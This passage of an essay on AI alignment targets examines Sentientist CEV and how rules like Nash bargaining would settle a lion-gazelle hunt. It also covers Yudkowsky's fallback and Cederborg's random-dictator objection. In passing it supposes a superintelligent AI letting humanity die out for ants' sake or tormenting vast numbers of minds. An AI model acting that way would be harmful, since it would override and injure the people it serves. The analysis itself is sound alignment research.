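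An AI following Moret's rule could favor one side because it has more members, even if the two sides don't agree. Suppose the AI thinks that a screwworm larva has a 1% chance of wanting anything, and that its wish for food would be a tenth as strong as a deer's wish to live. Each larva then counts for a thousandth of the deer. One batch of 300 larvae counts for 0.3 of a deer, so the deer wins. Four batches in the same wound count for 1.2, so the larvae win, although no larva wants anything different. If the larvae really agreed to leave the deer alone, their number would not matter.

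The AI could avoid this particular result by moving the larvae to a dish of food, but the food would then resolve the conflict without the AI having to weigh the larvae against the deer.

Moret also calls predators' preferences "corrupted", which suggests he expects extrapolation to correct them. Learning more gives a lion little reason to care about gazelles, so the correction would have to come from the cooperative character that the procedure adds. Moret's paper does not distinguish between the wishes a predator's model would develop from its own wants and those the designers would give it.

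### Yudkowsky's fallback for uncaring volitions

Yudkowsky has his own precaution against volitions that turn out badly. He imagines that 90% of people are selfish even after extrapolation, and would vote to make it legal to own artificial people as slaves as long as they themselves were among the owners. To guard against this, the AI would go through several steps:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive and works out what they want together, without acting on it.
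2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and asks whether they would find the result too horrible to allow. They can only accept or reject it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards any decision process that, given superior power, would not bother to extrapolate others or care about their welfare.
4. The contributors judge the new result. If they reject this one as well, the AI shuts down safely.

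His version starts from existing humans, so it would have to be extended to cover animals. It would then remove prey as well as predators, as the case of the ichneumon wasp showed, even though a gazelle only fails to care and does not kill to live as a lion does. The rule would not affect parasites without a nervous system, because they have no volition to discard.

Yudkowsky justifies the third step by arguing that the people it removes would have excluded others themselves. This answers someone who demands to take part, but it fits animals badly. A gazelle makes no such demand and has never claimed that disregarding others is acceptable, so removing it would punish it for lacking an idea it could not have.

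A gentler version would remove only beings that would harm others for their own ends. The gazelle would then mostly keep its influence and the lion would lose it. But the lion would lose any say in whether it got other food, so the AI would have no reason of its own to feed the lion.

Yudkowsky also speaks of discarding parts of a mind instead of the whole. The AI might drop the lion's desire to catch live prey and keep its desires for food, rest and the safety of its cubs. The result would be much like feeding the lion manufactured meat. This might work for a lion if its desires can be separated, but very little of a female ichneumon wasp's mind would be left once the AI had removed her search for hosts. In either case, the conflict would disappear because the AI had removed one side of it before looking for agreement.

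How many humans the fallback would remove depends on who counts as "others". If only people count, it removes those who would rule over their neighbours. If animals count too, it also removes those who would keep factory farms running when they had no need to. The 2026 essay predicts that people will stop making farm animals suffer once they can have the same meat without it. Even then, a strict version of the fallback might remove people who would leave wild animals alone because they think it wrong to rule them. It might remove Palmer and keep McMahan, which would settle their dispute by excluding one side.

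### Ants, salmon and other objections

Commenters on LessWrong challenged Moret most on the number of animals. There are roughly 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for each person. Even if each ant's interests counted for only a millionth of a person's, ants together would outweigh humanity. One commenter added that the resources that support one person could support many millions of ants. An AI that gave ants equal weight would therefore have a reason to replace people with ants.

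Moret answered that the AI would follow what ants would want after extrapolation, which might be very different from what they want now. Extrapolated ants might, for example, want the AI to make ants more intelligent. The AI would also look for the outcome that respected the most volitions together, so it would let humanity die out only if no other physically possible outcome did better. He thought this unlikely but not impossible. Human survival would then depend on the AI finding an outcome that accommodates both humans and ants, and preferring it to one that suits ants slightly better.

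Another commenter imagined a vast alien civilisation whose members each mildly disliked the existence of humans. If the AI simply added up wishes, their distaste could outweigh humanity's wish to live. Moret replied that the AI might find a way to satisfy both sides. A third person pointed out that ordinary CEV carries a similar danger, since any procedure that combines a group's values can let a majority overrule a minority.

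The practical objections concerned ecosystems. A critic asked how the AI would feed predators, get them to accept the food (some snakes eat only moving prey), give insects medical care and prevent famine once nothing killed them, and said the result would be a planet-sized zoo. Fertility control would also be complicated in species with many young. One pair of salmon can lay thousands of eggs, so if all of them survived, the AI could let only about one pair breed in each river, and the next generation would be siblings. To avoid this, it would need a contraceptive that left every pair with about two young.

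In reply, Moret said he expected animals' extrapolated volitions to favour something like David Pearce's plan to edit out predators' urge to hunt, unless they preferred that the AI make animals more intelligent. A gazelle's extrapolated volition would very probably favour Pearce's plan. A lion's might too if the lion only wanted food, but Moret does not explain why a lion that also wanted to hunt would give up hunting. He added that he saw nothing morally wrong with intervening in nature, which defenders of wild animals' sovereignty dispute.

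The exchange affected him. He wrote that the comments had lowered his confidence that anyone should implement Sentientist CEV, all things considered.

### Moret's own reservations

In the paper itself, Moret claims only that there are *pro tanto* reasons for Sentientist CEV, meaning reasons that others could outweigh. One of his worries is that a better goal may fail in worse ways. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and then misjudge what they felt. A programming error might also reverse the goal, so that the AI did the opposite of what every sentient being wanted. Some of these accidents would be less likely or less harmful if the AI's goal covered fewer beings.

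He also warns that if some of the people in charge strongly preferred ordinary CEV, trying to include every animal might provoke a backlash that left animals worse off than if nobody had tried. Yudkowsky was also concerned with what other people will accept, but Moret treats this as a practical obstacle, not as a reason to think exclusion is fair.

*AI Alignment*, a later paper he wrote with the philosopher Peter Singer and others, argues more modestly that developers should give AI systems at least a basic level of concern for animals, and prevent harm to them where this requires little sacrifice. That could change how an AI advises a farmer or a food company. Giving up hunting may be a great sacrifice for a lion, so it is unclear what the principle implies for predators.

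### Giving an AI values instead of volitions

Animal advocates have recently asked what values they would want an AI to have, an approach that avoids extrapolating animals' volitions. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* (2026) arranges these values from broad principles, such as compassion and fairness, to specific outcomes, such as using gene drives to abolish suffering in the wild. Broad principles leave most decisions to a superintelligent AI, while specific outcomes risk locking in a mistake people make now.

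Moret is 98% confident that AI systems should treat animals as sentient, but only 85% confident that they should work to reduce suffering and increase happiness, because something else, such as autonomy, might matter more. This doubt matters for predation because an AI that cares only about happiness has a reason to intervene in every hunt, while one that cares about animals' autonomy has some reason to leave them alone.

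The article also shows how little anyone knows about the weights that Moret's rule would need. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated how much pleasure and suffering different animals can feel compared with a human. Its median was 0.515 for a pig, with a 90% range from 0.005 to 1.031, and 0.031 for a shrimp, with a range from 0 to 1.149. With ranges this wide, a comparison between a shrimp and the fish that eats it could favour either animal.

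Developers cannot yet give an AI a list of beliefs with exact degrees of confidence and expect it to act on them. One alternative is to train it on cases that advocates agree about, such as that a purchasing system should pay slightly more for eggs from better-treated hens. The AI would infer a general rule from many such cases. Nobody knows whether it would then apply that rule to gene drives against predation in a way that people would approve of after reflection, and the article calls this question urgent.

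It also looks for the smallest set of values that would make the future good for animals, and suggests extending compassion and fairness to every being that can suffer or has autonomy, whatever it is made of. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* similarly proposes starting with partial inclusion and moving towards complete inclusion. It notes that the AI company Anthropic already mentions animal welfare in the document that guides its Claude model.

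These values would rule out much of what people do to animals, but they do not settle whether a predator should catch its prey. Compassion favours both the fleeing gazelle and the hungry lion, and it is unclear what fairness requires when one animal can live only by killing others. The 2026 essay that mentions anglerfish proposes ecosystems whose animals do not suffer, either because they feel nothing or because the AI has turned them into peaceful herbivores. Its author hesitates to give present animals a large say in the future, partly because resources are finite, but wants to keep the option open until people understand the question better.

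## One hunt put to five decision rules

Compassion and fairness do not settle whether the AI should stop the hunt, and neither does adding both animals to the extrapolation base. An AI that knows what the lion and the gazelle would each want still needs a rule for combining those wants. Some rules would leave it *paralysed*, taking no action because no option has enough agreement. Others might make it *permissive*, letting each animal act on its own wants so that predation continues, or might lead it to intervene.

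### Four options

Suppose an AI has extrapolated one lion and one gazelle far enough to correct their mistakes, without giving either new concerns. The AI can do one of four things. The scores in the table are invented. They cover the rest of each animal's life and run from 0, for an outcome that gives the animal nothing it wants, to 100, for one that gives it everything it wants.

| Option (invented scores) | Lion | Gazelle | Total | Lower score |
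|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Leave the hunt alone | 60 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| B. Stop the hunt and do no more | 0 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| C. Stop the hunt, feed the lion food made without animals, limit the herd's births | 50 | 65 | 115 | 50 |
| D. Alter the lion so that it grazes | 10 | 65 | 75 | 10 |

A scores only 60 for the lion because hunting is dangerous and many hunts fail. The gazelle may outrun this lion, but it will have to outrun others. Under B the lion starves, while the gazelle is safe until the herd runs short of grass. Under C the lion loses the hunt but keeps its meals, and the gazelle has fewer young than it might have had. Under D the lion survives but loses most of what it wanted, and the gazelle has to share the grass with it.

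The least certain number is the lion's 50 for C, since the evidence on whether lions want more than food is thin.

### The coherence rule of 2004

Yudkowsky's definition of coherence requires strong agreement that isn't countered by strong disagreement. Compared with option A, B gives the gazelle 60 more points and the lion 60 fewer. Yudkowsky wants coherence to be easier to break than to create, so an objection has to count for more than equally strong support, and B fails. C gives the gazelle 55 more points than A and the lion 10 fewer. The essay doesn't settle whether a 10-point loss amounts to strong disagreement.

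One way to fill the gap is to choose a number *k*, which says how many points gained it takes to make up for one point lost. An option then passes if

gains > *k* × losses

C passes if *k* is below 5.5, so the AI stops the hunt and feeds the lion when *k* is 2 or 3, but lets the hunt proceed when *k* is 6. D passes only if *k* is below 1.1, so almost any extra weight on objections protects the lion from being turned into a grazer. If *k* is 1, an option passes whenever its total is higher than A's, and as *k* grows, the rule comes closer to requiring everyone's consent. The coherence rule is therefore a range of rules, and the choice of *k* determines whether the AI intervenes in the hunt.

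The number of animals matters too, because coherence increases as more of them agree. If a hundred gazelles scored the options as this one does, together they would gain 6,000 points from B and the lion would lose 60. B would pass at any *k* below 100, and the AI would let the lion starve.

Yudkowsky's rule about influence makes this worse for the lion, because it requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. B prevents one hunt, while C sets up a way of life with regular meals and a limit on births. The AI would therefore need less agreement for B than for C, although the two animals together do far better under C. A designer could correct this by counting the lion's starvation as another event to prevent.

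### Consent, totals and the worse-off animal

A *unanimity* rule is stricter. Measured from A, it lets the AI act only if neither animal ends up worse off than if the AI left the hunt alone. B, C and D all leave the lion below 60, so none of them passes. C fails even though the lion would lose only 10 points and the gazelle would gain 55.

Choosing the *highest total* gives C, with 115. The total doesn't depend on who gets the points, so the rule ranks A, where the lion hunts, equal to B, where the lion starves.

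Adding the scores assumes that a lion's point is worth as much as a gazelle's. If each of the lion's points were worth six of the gazelle's, A would total 370 and C 365, and the AI would leave the hunt alone. Nobody knows the right ratio, as the very wide estimates for pigs and shrimp showed. The AI could avoid choosing one by rescaling each animal's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 100. The totals are then 100 for A, 100 for B, 175 for C and about 108 for D, whatever units the AI started with. But rescaling assumes that every animal, whether a fly or a deer, has equally much at stake.

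*Priority to the worse off* also gives C. In its strict form, the AI picks the option in which the lower of the two scores is highest. A milder form counts every gain but gives more weight to gains at the bottom of the scale, for example by adding the square roots of the scores. C wins again, with about 15.1 against 11.2 for D.

This rule does not consider who causes the harm. Under A the worse-off animal is the gazelle, but under the other three options it is the lion, and the AI then prioritizes the lion's interests even though the lion attacked. Someone who thinks an aggressor forfeits some protection will object, but it is hard to see how a lion could forfeit anything.

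### How Nash bargaining works

The American mathematician John Nash published the fifth rule in 1950. It applies to two parties who can both gain from a deal and who know what each will have without one, which is called the *baseline*. For each possible deal, the rule multiplies the two parties' gains over the baseline, and it chooses the deal with the largest product.

Suppose Ann and Ben can share £100 only if they agree on how to split it. Multiplying their gains gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 for an equal split, 2,400 for a 60–40 split and 900 for a 90–10 split, so they should split the money equally. Now suppose somebody else will pay Ann £40 if the talks fail, so only what she gets above £40 counts as her gain. The equal split now gives 10 × 50 = 500, while £70 for Ann and £30 for Ben gives 30 × 30 = 900, the largest possible product. Ann gets more because she would lose less if the talks failed.

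In general, if the baseline is worth *l* to the lion and *g* to the gazelle, and an option gives them *L* and *G*, the AI picks the option with the largest value of

(*L* − *l*) × (*G* − *g*)

among those that leave neither animal below its baseline.

Multiplying has an advantage over adding because the choice of units does not affect which split wins. If Ann counted her money in pence, every product would be a hundred times larger and the same split would still win. The AI therefore does not need to know how a lion's points compare with a gazelle's. Nash also proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: it never passes over a deal that both parties would prefer, it treats parties in identical positions alike, it gives the same result whatever the units, and its result does not change if a deal that nobody would have chosen is removed.

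Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also applied the method to moral uncertainty. Their 2019 paper, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treats the moral theories a person is unsure between as parties to a negotiation. In the version published in 2024, they report that a form of Nash's solution does much of what they had hoped for, but so does a rival method that puts the theories' scores on a common scale and averages them. They leave open which is better. The stretched scores for the lion and the gazelle are a simple form of that rival method, and they favour C.

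### Choosing what happens without a deal

If A is the baseline, bargaining fails because the lion already has 60 and no option gives it more. A commenter on the LessWrong forum noted that negotiations work only as long as each party thinks the likely result is better than having no deal. Strong parties can therefore refuse many proposals, and the lion is the strong party here because it can hunt without the gazelle's agreement.

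In ordinary bargaining, the parties have to accept the fallback, which is whatever happens if they fail to agree. A superintelligent AI could stop any hunt, so it would have to choose the fallback itself. If it chose B, the gazelle would get 70 without a deal and would refuse every other outcome, and the lion would starve. The lion could likewise block every deal if the AI made the lion's favourite outcome the fallback.

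A coin toss over who decides is a less one-sided baseline. The lion would choose A if it won, and the gazelle would choose B. On average the toss is worth 30 to the lion and 40 to the gazelle.

| Option | Lion's gain over the toss | Gazelle's gain over the toss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30 | −30 | no deal |
| B | −30 | +30 | no deal |
| C | +20 | +25 | 500 |
| D | −20 | +25 | no deal |

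Only C is better for both than leaving the matter to chance, so C wins.

The result depends on using a fair coin, which gives one lion as much power as all its prey. If the lion's chance of deciding is *p*, the toss is worth 60*p* to the lion and 70 − 60*p* to the gazelle. Both prefer C to the toss only if *p* lies between one in twelve and five in six. If the AI instead drew one animal at random from a lion and a hundred gazelles, the draw would be worth about 69 to each gazelle, so the gazelles would turn C down. Where parasites outnumber their hosts, as they often do, the draw would favour the parasites.

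### A lion that wants food and a lion that wants the chase

The lion's score for C depends on what it wants from hunting. A lion that hunts only to eat would prefer regular meals to the risk of injury, and might score C at 65. One that wants to chase live prey might score it at 20. The other scores can stay the same.

| Rule | C worth 50 to the lion | C worth 65 (wants only food) | C worth 20 (wants the chase) |
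|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence rule of 2004 | C if *k* is below 5.5 | C whatever *k* is | C if *k* is below about 1.4 |
| Unanimity measured from A | nothing passes | C | nothing passes |
| Highest total | C (115) | C (130) | C (85) |
| Priority to the worse off | C (50) | C (65) | C (20) |
| Nash bargaining from A | no deal | C | no deal |
| Nash bargaining from the coin toss | C | no deal | no deal |

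The highest total and priority to the worse off both select C every time, because neither gives A special status. They would reject C only if the lion's score for it fell below 10. Under these two rules, the AI does not have to find out exactly what lions want, but it also takes 40 points, without asking, from a lion that loves the chase.

Unanimity and bargaining from A give a different result once the lion prefers C. Nothing about the gazelle has changed, so under these rules its life depends on the lion's taste for hunting.

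The coin toss gives the oddest result, because a deal is harder to reach when the lion wants only food. That lion would choose C if it won the toss, and C is nearly as good for the gazelle as B. The toss is now worth 32.5 to the lion and 67.5 to the gazelle. Agreeing to C would give the gazelle only 65, so it does better to refuse and take the toss. The lion then gets nothing to eat half the time and averages 32.5. The more demanding lion got a certain 50, because the gazelle had more to fear from losing the toss to it.

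For the lion that wants the chase, a mixture of options is better than the toss for both animals, though no single option is. If the AI allowed about 35 of every 100 hunts and applied C to the rest, the lion would average about 34 and the gazelle about 46, compared with 30 and 40 from the toss. Of all such mixtures, this one has the largest product. A gazelle might accept this hunting quota before it knew which hunts the AI would allow, but a gazelle in an allowed hunt would not, and extrapolation would not make it forget which hunt it is in.

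### Paralysed or permissive

Under unanimity or bargaining from A, the AI is paralysed whenever the lion scores C below 60. A permissive AI would also leave the hunt alone, but deliberately, perhaps because its designers regard wild animals as sovereign communities. The gazelle gets 10 either way. If the lion came to prefer C, the paralysed AI would carry it out, but the permissive AI would wait for the animals to arrange it between themselves, which they cannot do.

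The paralysis comes partly from having only four options. Suppose the AI put out food for the lion and left it free to hunt. The lion would lose nothing and might score this at 65. Cats on the meat-rich food brought home about 36% less prey than expected, and if a lion's hunting fell by as much, the gazelle would recover about 36% of the 60 points between A and B and score roughly 32. Both animals do better than under A, so the option passes unanimity. Arbital argues similarly that when people cannot agree on pizza toppings, an AI could at least feed the starving ones something they like, and that anyone who denies this is help because it is not perfectly coherent has misunderstood what helping is.

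This option does not replace C under the other rules. Its total is 97, its lower score is 32, and C still wins from the coin toss. It is attractive only if the lion has a veto. It also lacks C's limit on births, so the herd could outgrow its grass.

Yudkowsky's instruction that the AI should keep acceptable options open, instead of deciding for itself, favors stopping the hunt for now, though it may look like an argument for allowing it. A gazelle that the lion kills today has no options left, whereas a lion that misses a meal can eat tomorrow. An AI that wanted to keep the question open would therefore feed the lion and keep both animals alive while it looked for an answer. A critic could reply that a postponement the AI renews every day amounts to a policy of stopping the hunt, and that the lion loses the hunt in the meantime. This is true, but unlike the gazelle's death, the loss of the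 hunt can be reversed.

Yudkowsky would have the AI suspend itself when volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate. This does not leave the question undecided either, because lions keep hunting while the programmers think.

### Answering for what the AI allows

All these verdicts depend on whether the AI is responsible only for what it does or also for what it allows. If it is responsible only for what it does, A needs no justification, because under A the AI does nothing to anyone. B, C and D interfere with the lion, so they need its consent, which it refuses, and the hunt goes ahead.

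If the AI is also responsible for what it allows, leaving the hunt alone (A) is one of its four choices and needs consent like the others. Suppose each animal may refuse any option if it prefers another. The gazelle refuses A, C and D because it prefers B, and the lion refuses B, C and D because it prefers A, so no option passes. Even if the lion wanted only food, the gazelle would refuse C because B gives it five more points. The AI cannot avoid the problem by declining to choose, because that would leave the hunt alone, which is A.

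The test becomes usable if the AI compares the size of the complaints instead of giving each animal a veto. The gazelle falls 60 points short of its best option under A, and the lion falls 60 points short of its best option under B. The largest complaint is 50 under D and 10 under C. If the lion wants the chase, its complaint against C rises to 40, which is still smaller than the largest complaint against any other option.

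Moret takes the wider view of responsibility, counting both what the AI causes and what it allows when he assesses the risk of astronomical suffering. Yudkowsky comes close to this view in the 2004 essay, where he suggests that the AI should set a small number of background rules and leave the details of people's lives to them. By rules he means the way nature appears to behave. His example of a present rule is that people grow weak and sick with age and die, which he says is the opposite of what he would prefer. If an AI may replace ageing with something better, a process is not exempt from change just because nobody designed it, and the AI could treat hunting as a background rule too.

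The narrower view has support too, since Delon and Purves rely on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. But people blame a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown, because saving swimmers is the lifeguard's job. An AI that extrapolates the gazelle's volition to serve it looks more like the lifeguard than a passer-by. An AI that extrapolates only human volition has no such duty to the gazelle, unless the humans want it to have one.

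An AI can also hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it without thinking that allowing it is fine. It might count a point it takes from an animal as heavily as two or three points it fails to provide, which makes *k* two or three. With these scores, C passes whenever *k* is below 5.5, so a moderate belief in the difference is not enough to protect the hunt. If the lion wants the chase, C passes only when *k* is below about 1.4, and a moderate belief is enough.

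### Cederborg's objection to the coin toss

With more than two parties, the coin toss becomes a *random-dictator* baseline, in which each party has an equal chance of deciding everything. The idea comes from the parliamentary model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Arbital adopted the model for CEV. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain over what the AI will do as if a lottery would pick the winning proposal, with each proposal's chance equal to its share of the votes. The proposal with the most votes actually wins, but bargaining as if there were a lottery gives small groups some influence. Otherwise, any solid majority could do what it liked to everyone else.

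In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg showed that this arrangement gives the most power to those who want to hurt others. He imagines a tiny number of fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and sincerely want the AI to punish them as severely as it can. Voting for the maximum punishment gives it a small chance in the pretended lottery. Even a small chance of something so terrible is enough to make the heretics' delegates accept a lesser punishment for certain if the fanatics drop their demand. Most delegates on both sides then vote for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

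The lesser punishment could still be appalling. The AI only has to be able to think of something much worse, and a superintelligent AI always could. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that this heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments those minds for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

Arbital printed a concession from Yudkowsky in 2023. He accepted the objection and gave a simpler version. Suppose 1% of people want Hell for everybody but themselves, and Hell is a hundred times as bad as Heaven is good. Call Heaven 1, nothing at all 0 and Hell −100. For everyone else, the random-dictator baseline is then worth at best

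0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99% would accept a deal that gave them nothing and let the fanatics use every resource in the universe, as long as the fanatics did not create Hell. Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

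Some readers thought the danger was remote. One commenter doubted that anybody would want eternal torture after extrapolation, and expected true fanatics to be too rare to count for much. Cederborg replied that the flaw does not depend on religion or on any particular population, because the rule gives the largest bonus to whoever in the group is most determined to hurt others. The flaw does not need astronomical stakes either. Another reader suggested the example of five people sharing cake and spanking, one of whom is a sadist.

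### Whether a predator has the same power

A lion does not want the gazelle to do badly as an end in itself. It would gain nothing from a worse death for the gazelle, so it has no use for the AI's ability to invent one. If the lion were in charge, it would only go on hunting, and the gazelle would get its 10 points.

But the arithmetic of the baseline does not depend on motive. Yudkowsky's description of the troublemakers includes those whose wants merely happen to ruin things for others. Suppose one being in a hundred were a parasitoid wasp, and a world arranged to suit wasps were a hundred times as bad for the other beings as the best world was good. The sum would again be −0.01, although the wasps bore their hosts no ill will. The lion's case shows the same effect on a small scale. The lion that would hunt if it won the toss got 50, while the one that would have accepted C got 32.5 on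 average. The first lion got a better deal because it posed a threat to the gazelle, even though it did not intend one.

Harmless predators and fanatics differ more in what it takes to satisfy them. A lion that hunts for food stops threatening the gazelle if it is fed, and the wasp might likewise accept artificial capsules in place of the caterpillar. The gazelle and the caterpillar lose very little by this. A fanatic can't be satisfied this way, because the fanatic wants other people to suffer. A lion that wants a live animal truly trying to escape falls between the two. It needs the gazelle to be afraid, or at least to flee, but only as much as a hunt involves, and satisfying it takes the quota of 35 hunts in a hundred.

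Cederborg's remedy is for the AI to count a want about a person only if the want expresses concern for that person's welfare, or if the person would approve of the AI counting it. Applied to animals, this would work much like Yudkowsky's idea of discarding the uncaring parts of a mind. A lion that hunts only to eat would lose nothing it cared about, but a lion that wants the chase itself would have that want excluded before any bargaining began.

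The remedy also protects the lion. If others want to turn it into a grazer only for the gazelle's sake, the lion's refusal would exclude their preference. The case is less clear if they believe the lion would be better off grazing, because the AI would then have to decide whether this counts as concern for the lion.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a later post, argues that the problem is the idea of building an AI that does what a group wants. In a group of billions, each member has little influence over which preferences about that member the AI adopts. Including every sentient being would reduce that influence further. The gazelle's objection to being eaten and the lion's objection to eating grass would each be one among quadrillions.
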